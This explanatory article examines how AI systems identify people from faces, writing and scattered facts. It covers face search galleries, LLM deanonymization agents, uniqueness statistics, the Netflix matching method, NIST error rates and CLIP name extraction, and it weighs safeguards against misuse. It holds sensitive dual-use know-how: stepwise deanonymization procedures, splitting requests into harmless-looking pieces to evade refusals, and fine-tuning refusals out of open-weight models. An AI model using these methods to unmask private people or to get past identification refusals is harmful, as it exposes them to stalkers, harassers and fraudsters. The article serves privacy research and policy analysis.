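# Limiting AI's ability to identify individuals as a safeguard against targeted misuse

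## Identifying a person, and the places where the ability can be withheld

AI systems can name a stranger from their face, an anonymous post, or a few facts they let slip in different places. A name often leads quickly to an address, an employer or a list of relatives, which a stalker, a swindler or a secret police force can use to reach the person. Some developers and lawmakers therefore practise withholding, meaning any deliberate step that keeps an AI system from identifying people. Whether a step protects anyone depends largely on what it blocks, because "identifying a person" covers several different operations, and blocking one can leave the rest available.

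A 2024 demonstration combined most of these operations. Two Harvard students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, wore Meta's camera glasses and looked at strangers. A face search engine, which 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* identifies as PimEyes, matched a stranger's face to other photographs of the same person from around the web. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, extracted a name from the text that came with the results. Searching for that name on FastPeopleSearch, a people-search site, then gave a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives. *I-XRAY*, the students' own account of the project, credits the LLM with making the whole process automatic. They never released the system. According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they instead published instructions for removing oneself from the databases.

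Identification, which engineers call a one-to-many search, means finding who a person is among many candidates, as in getting from the stranger's face to her name. Verification is a one-to-one check of a claimed identity. If the same stranger hands over a student card, the system only has to check whether her face matches the photograph on it. Verification can be turned into identification, since anyone who can easily run a one-to-one check can run it against a thousand photographs in turn. That is presumably why the version of GPT-4 with image input that OpenAI released in 2023 declined both to name people in pictures and to say whether two pictures showed the same person, as Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* reported at the time.

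Suppose the stranger also posts on a forum under a pseudonym. Attaching her name to that account is re-identification, also called deanonymization, which means linking a name to data or an account that had its name removed or never had one. A system that reads her posts and concludes that she is about twenty, studies engineering and grew up in Ohio, without naming her, has done attribute inference. This is often a major step toward re-identification because it builds a profile of the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes deanonymization as building such a profile from an anonymous person's posts and then matching it to a known identity.

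The last step in the students' chain, from name to address, is a lookup that chatbots can also do. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism gave the names of 33 private people to xAI's chatbot, Grok, and got a correct and current home address for ten. Seven more answers contained an old home address, and four a work address. For the remaining 12, Grok gave details of other people, often a list of people with similar names. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) connects such answers to data brokers, the firms that compile and sell personal records. A model that refuses to identify any face can still supply an address to a user who got the name elsewhere.

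### Three routes to a name

A system can produce a name from memory. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, is trained on enormous numbers of captioned photographs. If one face often appears with the same name, the model may later give the name without outside help, because the association is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This probably works for a head of state and fails for a student whose face appeared in the training data twice or never. Training on text leaves similar associations. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training sets include the forums Hacker News and Reddit, so a model that seems to infer who a forum user is may partly be recalling it. But they note that their models matched more accounts when allowed to reason for longer. This is some evidence of inference, though longer reasoning might also help a model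 retrieve stored information.

The I-XRAY glasses instead relied on a gallery, a stored set of known people against which a system compares a face, a text or a profile. The software turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar faces lie close together, and returns the nearest entries. All the information about particular people is in the gallery, not the software. POGO's *Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes* explains that the need for a gallery once limited face recognition to governments, which had mugshots and driving-licence photographs, until companies began copying pictures from social media in bulk. Clearview AI, whose face search many police forces use, claimed 30 billion images by 2023. One early source was the payment app Venmo, which showed users' names and photographs in a public feed. "Getting a facial recognition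 algorithm is pretty easy now," the reporter Kashmir Hill told Understanding AI; Clearview stood out because of its database.

A gallery search may not return a name. PimEyes, for example, returns matching pictures and leaves the user to follow them up, although CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* found that the name might be only a few clicks away. A gallery can also hold writing samples instead of faces. Stylometry, which identifies an author by how a text is written, compares an anonymous text with samples by known writers.

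The remaining route is search and reasoning over public sources. The system is usually an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent a summary of a person's posts, without names, handles or direct links, and had it search the web, collect candidates and check each against the clues. The agent doesn't need a stored face or profile to match against, because it can combine details from staff pages, conference programmes and old comments.

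Each of these routes needs its own safeguard. Removing a private person's captioned photographs from the training data helps prevent a model from identifying them from memory, but it does not affect PimEyes. Closing a gallery stops face search, but an agent can still reason from a job title and a home town. The search route is hard to restrict because it relies on public pages and on abilities (summarising, searching, comparing) that are most of what people want from a model. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block it, since an attacker can split the job into requests that each look harmless. I-XRAY illustrates the same problem with faces. Judging by its builders' account, the language model worked on text and the search engine matched the faces, so a model trained to refuse every question about a face would still have worked in this system.

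### Four places to withhold the ability

A developer can leave material that ties names to faces or private details out of the training data, so that the model never learns the association. After training, the developer can use unlearning, which changes the model's weights so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge. Both methods limit what the model remembers, but they do little to stop it from identifying people through a gallery or search engine that the user supplies.

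The limits most users encounter are on the system's behaviour, in the form of refusals and filters. A refusal is a trained or instructed response in which the model declines a request it may well be able to fulfil, and a filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Both can in principle cover all three routes, but they depend on the system detecting from the request that someone is trying to find a person.

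A company can also withhold the ability through its product, by choosing what to connect to the model and whom to let in. It can build no gallery, attach no search tool, or restrict its customers. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said of face recognition in 2011, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." Clearview stopped offering its search to individual customers across the United States under a legal settlement in 2022. These decisions can be very effective, because a user can't persuade a chatbot to search a gallery it doesn't have. They are also easy to reverse, since a later update can restore what an earlier one removed. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed code for an unreleased feature called NameTag a day after WIRED found it, by which time the software was on 50 million phones.

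The four places also differ in how well a safeguard works once someone outside the company has the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the company's filters and customer rules don't apply to downloaded copies. The copies keep the model's trained refusals, but a new owner can try to remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Only knowledge that the model never had, or has really lost, is still unavailable to the new owner, who may be able to teach it to the model.

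### Who misuses it, and what they can afford

Understanding AI gives a simple example of misuse. A man in a bar asks a woman for her number and she declines. He photographs her, uploads the picture and turns up at her workplace the next day. He has a phone and perhaps enough money for PimEyes, which cost $29.99 a month in 2023 according to Athnasious's *Introducing PimEyes, the seedy search engine used by paedophiles*. He will not train a model or scrape a billion photographs himself. Real cases are similar. IAPP's *Facial recognition sites identify adult film actors* summarises a WIRED report on a man who uploaded screenshots of performers to PimEyes, sometimes got their legal names, and used what he found to work out where the women lived.

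A harassment group has the same tools and many more hours to use them. Users of the message board 4chan have used PimEyes, which does not check who its users are, to stalk women photographed in public, according to *Face Recognition for the Masses*, an article from deeplearning.ai. Groups also act on a name faster than anyone can check the story behind it. Vice's *How Normal People Deployed Facial Recognition on Capitol Hill Protesters* describes how a crowd on Twitter used one PimEyes result to trace a bearded man to a car dealership. Within hours he no longer worked there. The woman he had supposedly attacked then said that he had been helping her, and a day later that he might have hurt her after all. The search may well have found the right man, but the crowd still did not know what he had done.

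A fraud ring has money, some technical skill and no particular victim in mind. Lermen and colleagues paid between one and four dollars for each profile their agent worked on, so a ring could try a thousand people for a few thousand dollars and drop everyone the agent failed to name. They also cite work by Heiding and others, whose LLM agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information and wrote fraudulent emails that drew about as many clicks as emails written by human experts.

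A consumer chatbot that will not name faces is little obstacle to a state, which has galleries of licence photographs, employs investigators, and can run an open-weight model on its own machines with the refusals trained out. Automation lets a state try to identify many more people. A police force that could always unmask one dissident with a team of detectives might now try to identify the person behind every account that posted about a protest.

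People use the same face search for opposite purposes, which they don't disclose and the uploaded photograph doesn't reveal. Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* quotes a technology executive who used PimEyes to find out who was harassing him on Twitter, and another user who looked up the real identities of pornographic actresses.

### Practical obscurity

Most people are hard to find because nobody takes the trouble to look for them. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, after the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The case concerned the FBI's rap sheets, which collect a person's criminal record in one place. Much of the same information was available to anyone willing to search courthouse files. The Court held that freedom-of-information law did not require the government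 to release the rap sheets, and that people have a privacy interest in information that is public but difficult to get.

Hartzog and Selinger (2015) argue in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* that when information is hard to find or interpret, only people who think it worth the effort will do the detective work. Added difficulty therefore makes people more likely to give up, but they concede that it can never guarantee safety from someone competent and determined.

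A realistic aim for withholding is therefore to make finding someone harder. A refusal that an expert can get around in an afternoon may still protect the woman in the bar if the man with the phone would not spend that long. It protects her much less if he can switch to another tool that identifies her in a minute. Such a switch is called substitution, and much of the case against withholding depends on it.

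Language models lower the cost of identifying people. Lermen and colleagues say that their system used the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, at far lower cost, and they conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". The drop in cost is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is probably too strong if applied to everybody. The Hacker News users in their tests had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links, and the paper acknowledges that such people are likely to be easier to find than most.

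### Measuring success, and the evidence there is

How much a system makes identification easier also depends on how often it is right. Precision is the share of the names a system gives that are correct. PC Gamer's *Harvard students make utterly dystopic smart glasses that can instantly dox anyone* reports that in the video of I-XRAY, the glasses mistook one student for their twin and gave a plainly wrong name for another. Such mistakes lower precision. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system names correctly. There is a trade-off between the two, because a system that answers only when it is nearly certain makes few mistakes but misses many people. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed precision. The base rate is the share of the people searched for who are in the gallery. When it is low, most searches have no right answer, and even a fairly careful system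 can return mainly wrong names.

The importance of recall and precision depends on who is misusing the system. A fraud ring can tolerate low recall because it can always find another victim. A stalker is looking for one particular woman, so low recall protects her only if she is among the people the system misses. He can tolerate low precision, though, because he knows what she looks like and can check ten candidates by hand, which puts the other nine at risk if he mistakes one of them for her.

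Four kinds of evidence bear on withholding the ability to identify people. Experiments on people whose identities the researchers already know measure how well a capable user could identify someone from faces, writing style or scattered facts, though the subjects had often taken little care to hide. Refusal tests count how often a model declines a request to identify a person, so they cover casual misusers better than patient ones who break the task into pieces. Tests of filtered training data and of unlearning can show whether a model lacks the knowledge and whether fine-tuning brings it back, but they cover only what the model can do from memory. Evidence on what misusers do when they lose access to a tool comes from cases where companies and laws have restricted face recognition, and these cases have no control group.

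## How few facts single out one person

Almost any single fact about a person is also true of many others, but scattered facts can identify someone because very few people share all of them. Information theory measures in bits how much each fact narrows the possibilities. A fact that holds for half the population provides one bit, a fact that holds for a quarter provides two, and a fact that holds for one person in *n* provides log₂ *n*. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive.

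### Adding up the bits

Suppose a woman lives in an American postcode (a ZIP code) with 10,000 residents and does a job that one person in 10,000 does. If births fall evenly over 76 years, the number of people in the world who fit her description shrinks like this as each detail comes out:

| Fact | Share of people it fits | Bits | Running total | People expected to fit by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
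| Postcode | 1 in 800,000 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 10,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 5,000 |
| Birth date | 1 in 27,740 | 14.8 | 35.4 | 0.18 |
| Rare job | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 48.7 | 0.00002 |

Her birth date brings the total past 33 bits. If she never mentions it, the other three facts still add up to 33.9 bits, which means that on average 0.5 other people would fit. So a total just above 33 bits makes uniqueness likely but not certain. If each person has a chance *p* of fitting the description and the population is *n*, the chance that nobody else fits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. This is about 61% for postcode, sex and job, 84% for postcode, sex and birth date, and almost 100% for all four facts.

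John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a similar calculation for the United States alone. ZIP code, sex and birth date together provide 29.7 bits, and 29 would be enough to distinguish everyone in the population. Both calculations treat the facts as independent, which isn't quite true. Naval engineers, for example, are rare in most towns but common near shipyards.

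### Census forms and phone records

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calculated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of Americans. The census data gave the number of people in each age band in each ZIP code but not their birth dates, so she compared that number with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24 there are 4,380 combinations (six years, 365 days, two sexes). If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 people of that age, she counted all of them as unique, and otherwise none.

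This rule is crude. If 4,000 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them will have a combination to themselves, but the rule counts all 4,000 as unique. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page where people can check their own details, therefore gives the result as "at most 87 percent".

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, instead assumed that births fall evenly across the year and estimated how many people would share their birth date with no one else of the same gender and ZIP code. The estimate was 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked details of Sweeney's method and could not fully explain the gap between their figures, but suspected the way the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes. The counting rule probably accounts for much of the gap. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, Golle's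 figure drops from 63% to 0.2%.

Location can be just as revealing. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which recorded each phone's location to the nearest antenna and hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. The share varies by place. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, which used phone data from Shenzhen, it was nearly 75%, and extra points never raised it above about 80%. Larger datasets don't solve the problem, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, where the lowest estimate of the risk is 22%, well above the 5% that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. But to exploit this, an attacker has to know where the target was at several particular hours and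 obtain the phone company's records, which rules out most stalkers.

Companies and some statisticians raise a more general objection. A released dataset usually covers only a sample of people, so the only record that matches a man may belong to someone else with the same details. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye answered this objection with a statistical model that estimates from the sample how common each combination of details is in the full population, and therefore how likely any one match is to be correct. About 7% of the records that the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique.

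The model's best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans, though the underlying calculation is for Massachusetts and uses a 5% census sample. In 1997, Sweeney picked out the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by his ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using the model, Rocher and colleagues estimated a 77% chance that she had the right record. The chance would have been 99.8% if the data had also included his number of children (five).

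### The Netflix Prize method

What people mention in conversation, such as loving an obscure film last spring, is vaguer than a birth date, which either matches a record or doesn't. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) shows how to match people on such vague facts. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The attacker starts with a few films that the target has rated, plus rough scores and dates, and follows three steps.

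1. Weight each known film by its rarity. The weight is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so a film with 50 raters counts about three times as much as one with 100,000.
2. Score every subscriber in the dataset. Each known film that the subscriber also rated adds to the score, and it adds more if the film is rare and the ratings and dates are close. A wrong detail lowers the score without ruling the subscriber out.
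3. Compare the best score with the second best. If the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, return the best record. Otherwise, give no answer.

The method includes the last step because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target's record might well be missing. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this step by deleting the target's record and running the search again, and the method usually correctly returned no match.

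The method singled out 99% of subscribers using eight ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. The number of facts an attacker needs grows slowly with the number of records. Suppose the attacker knows *m* randomly chosen facts, and a wrong record has a chance *q* of agreeing with each one. Among *N* records, the chance that at least one wrong record agrees with all of them is at most *N* × *q*ᵐ. If *q* is 0.1 and the attacker accepts a 1% risk of error, eight facts are enough for half a million records and twelve for eight billion. In *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions*, Datta, Sharma and Sinha later proved theorems about when a variant of the method works.

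In all these tests the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records. There is much less evidence from tests using outside information. Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on the website IMDb and matched two of them to Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. Those margins are very large, but the researchers could not confirm the matches and presented them as a proof of concept.

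### Larger galleries

Most identification methods become less accurate as the number of people they search through grows, so a test on a few hundred people can greatly overstate how well a method would work on a million. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a way to forecast this decline in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*.

Their reasoning starts with people who share a description. If four people in the gallery fit a description equally well, a guess is right one time in four, so searching for each of them yields one correct match on average. The same is true for a group of any size. Accuracy across the gallery is therefore the number of distinct descriptions divided by the number of people. In a small gallery, nearly everyone has a unique description. As the gallery grows, a larger share of the people added match the description of someone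 already in it, and accuracy falls.

How quickly accuracy falls as the gallery grows depends on the entropy, which is the average number of bits in a description, and the tail complexity, which measures how much of the population has rare descriptions. Rocher and colleagues estimate both from accuracy in small galleries, then extrapolate to larger ones. They forecast that a method that is 99% accurate among 100 people and 80% accurate among 1,000 would be about 21% accurate among 10,000. For galleries ten times larger than those they had fitted, their forecasts were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

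Under this law, face recognition scales much better than stylometry, which identifies people by their writing style. A Google face recognition system and a stylometry program did about equally well among 100 people. Stylometry's accuracy drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates, while face recognition's hardly declines. The law predicts that a single photograph would correctly pick out 62% of people from a gallery of all 7.53 billion humans. That figure is less reliable than the contrast between the two methods, because the face data stopped at a million people. When Rocher and colleagues tested forecasts for galleries a thousand times larger than their data, the typical error for machine-learning methods was 23 points. The worldwide forecast is for a gallery more than 7,000 times larger than the data.

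Thirty-three bits about a particular person are enough to identify them, but the 33-bit rule is often applied to a dataset's average. Under the same model, an average of 33 bits guarantees little, because the data contain far more bits than needed about some people and far fewer about others. Even with an average of 40 bits, accuracy for the world's population could be 99% or 45%, depending on the tail of the distribution. A low average doesn't prove that people are safe either. If a method identifies 5% of people, they are likely to be those with unusual lives, who may have the most to fear.

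Language models have so far lost accuracy slowly as the number of candidates grows. In one test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, and recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. They project 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million by fitting a straight line against the logarithm of the number of candidates. Rocher and colleagues found that such projections can be much too high or much too low, so the figure for 100 million is little more than a guess.

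### When the person may not be in the gallery

The scaling law assumes that the person is somewhere in the gallery. Often nobody knows whether they are, and then precision depends heavily on the base rate. Lermen and colleagues give the formula:

Precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR)

- π is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of people in the gallery to whom the system gives somebody else's name.
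- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people outside the gallery to whom the system gives any name at all.

Take a system that correctly names half of the people in the gallery (TPR = 0.5), misnames 2% of them (FMR = 0.02), and wrongly names one outsider in a thousand (FPIR = 0.001). Now run a million searches:

| | π = 0.01 | π = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| People who are in the gallery | 10,000 | 100 |
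| Correct names | 5,000 | 50 |
| Wrong names for people in the gallery | 200 | 2 |
| Names for people outside it | 990 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 81% | 5% |

The system has the same error rates in both columns. In the second, about 19 of every 20 names it returns belong to the wrong person, because many more of the people searched for are not in the gallery. At these error rates, most of the names are wrong when fewer than about one in 480 of the people searched for is in the gallery.

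Lermen and colleagues report that their method, set to answer only when it is confident, would still find 9% of the identifiable Reddit users at 90% precision when π is 0.0001. This estimate is uncertain because they tested the method on only 5,000 people outside the gallery. One wrong name among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so the result requires that there were none. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is still compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700, which would make nearly all the names wrong. They do call their wider conclusion a conjecture.

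Low base rates hamper police who compare every face in a crowd with a list of suspects, but they hardly affect a man who knows that his former partner posts on a particular support forum. In his case the base rate π is close to one, the gallery is small, and he already has more than enough facts to identify her.

### From a unique description to a name

Proving in theory that a description fits only one person doesn't prove that anyone can find that person or will try. Finding them requires another source that contains the same facts together with a name. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) summarises a test in which Sweeney looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, of whom about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. She used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of the 579, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names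 were right, allowing for nicknames. On Golle's estimate, about 63% of such a group should be unique, so Sweeney left perhaps a third of the unique people unnamed, presumably because she found no list that included them.

One response is to publish less detail. This can work well for a short record, as Golle's drop from 63% to 0.2% indicates, but it works badly for a long one, such as years of forum posts. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) conclude in their retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, that blurring a few attributes fails when a dataset holds hundreds or thousands of observations about each person.

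The other response is to remove the ability from the AI system. This looks difficult for the Netflix method, because a general-purpose model can carry out the steps without special training. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents repeated the Netflix match from plain-language instructions. It may not be possible to remove this skill alone, since a model without it would also struggle to merge duplicate customer records or work out which of two John Smiths wrote a paper.

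## Experiments on faces and photographs

A photograph can reveal a person's identity through their face or through other details, such as a street sign, a work badge or the view from a window. Researchers have tested identification from faces far more than from other clues. Results differ greatly between systems that search a gallery and models that rely on what they learned in training.

### How a face search works

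A dedicated face recognition system compares a new photograph, called the probe, with its gallery in five steps.

1. **Detect.** The software finds the faces in the picture. If the head is too blurred or turned too far away, the search may end here.
2. **Align.** It rotates, scales and crops each face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions.
3. **Embed.** A neural network turns the face into an embedding, typically a few hundred numbers. Its developers trained it on many pictures of many people, adjusting it until pictures of one person lay close together and pictures of different people lay far apart. It therefore also works on people who were not in the training data.
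4. **Compare.** The system computes a similarity score between the probe and every face in the gallery, and sorts the results into a candidate list. A common score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
5. **Apply a threshold.** If the best score reaches a value that the system's owner has chosen, the system reports a match. Otherwise it reports that the person is not in the gallery.

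Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that the scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.9 does not mean the match is 90% likely to be right. Each developer also uses its own scale.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the miss rate as the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. The false alarm rate, which covers searches for people outside the gallery, is the FPIR from the precision formula above.

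Large galleries need very strict thresholds. Suppose photographs of two different people wrongly pass the threshold with probability *f*. If the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who is not in a gallery of *N* people raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, which is close to *Nf* when *Nf* is small. To keep false alarms to three in a thousand such searches with 12 million people in the gallery, *f* has to be about one in four billion.

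Relatives are a harder case than this calculation assumes. Grother and colleagues added a photograph of their co-author Mei Ngan to a gallery of 12 million mugshots, then searched it with a photograph of Ngan's sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores. A strict threshold would have rejected the match, but a stalker looking through the list by eye might accept it and, despite misidentifying the woman, find her family.

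Some searches don't use a threshold. The system at an airport gate needs one because nobody checks each match. A detective usually wants the most similar faces, whatever their scores, and examines them one by one. Most people who misuse face search probably do the same.

### NIST's error rates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers never see.

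In the March 2025 update of NIST's comparison, the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, at 0.07%, or seven misses in 10,000 searches (Biometric Update, *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*). The comparison sets the threshold to allow three false alarms per thousand searches (Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). In the newest results, from August 2026, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it took first place on a mugshot gallery of the same size and had cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since 2025. Its announcement gives no error rates.

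Face recognition has improved quickly. Grother and colleagues report that algorithms from one American company, Rank One Computing, missed 31% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million in 2018 and under 0.3% in 2023, with false alarms held at 1%. They also report that algorithms found a person's single portrait among 12 million others from pictures taken years apart, in shadow, in sunglasses and in full profile. Those are selected examples, and a few harder pictures of the same person failed. For one of them, the right entry was not among the first 50 candidates.

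Mugshots are taken in good light to get a clear picture. Webcam pictures are worse, but algorithms can still match them accurately. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm from Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches when it compared poor webcam images with 1.6 million good mugshots, and Keyless came only eleventh in the test. The test had no threshold, so it resembles the detective's search. However, the people in these pictures are sitting or standing in front of a camera, unlike a woman photographed from across a bar.

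Video of people who are not posing is closer to her situation. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage:

| Footage | People in gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
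| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the number of false alarms allowed ranged from one at the boarding gate to 200 in the arena. The zeros also rest on small samples. The boarding gate footage showed about 250 people, and an algorithm that misses one person in 200 on average would have a better than one in four chance of missing none of them.

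Image quality mattered more than gallery size. The highest miss rate, 20%, came from a gallery of only 935 people. Hom and colleagues attribute it to the images, since the test matched news footage of celebrities, often with their heads turned, against gallery pictures that were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. Search engines that collect faces from the web have galleries of this kind, so the 20% is probably a better guide to their performance than the 0.07% for mugshots. It is still only a rough guide, because such an engine may hold dozens of pictures of one person and needs to match only one of them.

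People can be recognised from farther away than they might expect. In tests with a long lens and cooperative subjects, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres, even through heat haze. Accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

Age matters more, at least for young people. Grother and colleagues report results for an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024, tested on a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. Among people whose gallery photograph had been taken ten years earlier, when they were teenagers, the algorithm failed to identify 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

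Error rates also differ between groups. One algorithm in NIST's examples raises false alarms for women born in East Asia about 200 times as often as for women born in Eastern Europe. The test gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gives the software more chances to make a false match, but that can't explain a gap this large. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST warns that the figures do not carry over to other galleries, but they do suggest that when someone acts on a false match, the person wrongly identified will more often come from some groups than from others.

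Most matches can still be wrong when few of the people scanned are on the watch list. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list, about 97% of the alarms will be false for a system with NEC's miss rate and three false alarms per thousand searches. NIST's miss rates don't reflect this problem because they count only searches for people NIST has put in the gallery.

### Names and faces that a model remembers

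A general vision-language model without a gallery can name only the faces it learned in training. Much of the research on this concerns CLIP, an image-text model OpenAI released in 2021, and open versions that others have trained since.

CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture. One network turns images into embeddings, another does the same for text, and training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its caption. If the training data contained many captioned photographs of a politician, her face will tend to score highly with "a photo of" followed by her name. Someone trying to identify a face can then use a list of names instead of a gallery of reference photographs.

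In *Does CLIP know my face?* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues tested whether a model had been trained on data about a particular person. They gave CLIP photographs of someone whose name they knew and had it choose between the true name and 999 others. Each photograph counted as one vote, and they repeated the vote with 20 different caption wordings. If the true name won often enough, they concluded that the person had been in the training data, since a model trained without data on that person should choose more or less at random.

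This is useful to someone who wants to know whether a model has learned their face. It is less useful to a stalker, because the true name has to be on the list from the start. The evidence was also narrow. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, a paper by Webster and Furon from the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, used a test set of roughly 500 people, mostly white American celebrities. In the experiments with one of the training sets, only eight of the people tested were not in the training data, far too few to measure the method's false positive rate.

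The original method also had a subtler weakness. If a photograph shows a Korean man and only three of the 1,000 names are Korean, CLIP can do well by favoring names that sound Korean. Webster and Furon suspected that this shortcut had produced false positives, so they repeated the test on a larger and more varied set of people. With false positives held to 1%, the original method detected between 45% and 55% of those whose names were in the training captions. Replacing the 999 other names with about a million raised the detection rate to between 58% and 61% for three of the four models they tried.

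### Finding the name without knowing it

Webster and Furon then turned the test into a real identification task, in which the searcher has photographs but doesn't know who is in them. They used about 8,000 public people from VGGFace2, a standard research collection of faces. About 7,000 of them had names that appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, the set of two billion captioned images used to train most of the tested models. The other 1,000 served as people the model should not know, and any name given for them counted as an error.

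The list of possible names included everyone in the test, plus about a million names of living people from Wikipedia. CLIP chose the best-fitting name for each photograph, and the method counted how often CLIP chose each name. It gave an answer only if the most frequent name was far enough ahead of the second. The Netflix method has the same rule, and it helps here for a similar reason, since wrong answers usually came when several names had similar counts, and those names often shared a first or last name.

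The share of people named correctly depended on the model, the number of photographs and the precision required. These are the results for the models trained on LAION-2B:

| Model | 99.5% precision, all photos | 99.5% precision, ten photos | 95% precision, all photos | 95% precision, ten photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | 32.5% | 18.7% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B-32 | 23.2% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 34.2% |
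| Evae-14 | 21.8% | 0.03% | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 15.9% | 1.4% | 41.8% | 34.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 38.6% | 30.0% |

"All photos" means several hundred pictures of each person on average. At 99.5% precision, the share of people named ranged from almost none to roughly a third, depending on the model. Model size does not explain the difference. ViT-H-14 and Evae-14 are among the largest of these models, but both named fewer people at this precision than ViT-B-32, the smallest.

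At 95% precision, the models' scores are much closer together, and having only ten photographs lowers them much less. A developer who reported only the first or second column could make some of these models look nearly safe. The last column, which ranges from 30% to 42%, is more relevant for someone willing to check a few wrong names.

The face itself provides most of the information, since heavily blurring it in the photographs reduced the success rate to almost nothing.

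Someone searching may not have a list of names to choose from, so Webster and Furon tried two ways of generating one. In the first, they trained a small language model, separately for each person, to write captions that CLIP would score highly for 50 photographs of that person. The captions improved by stages, and early attempts for John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, described other American politicians. The right name eventually appeared for 9% to 13% of people, depending on the version of CLIP.

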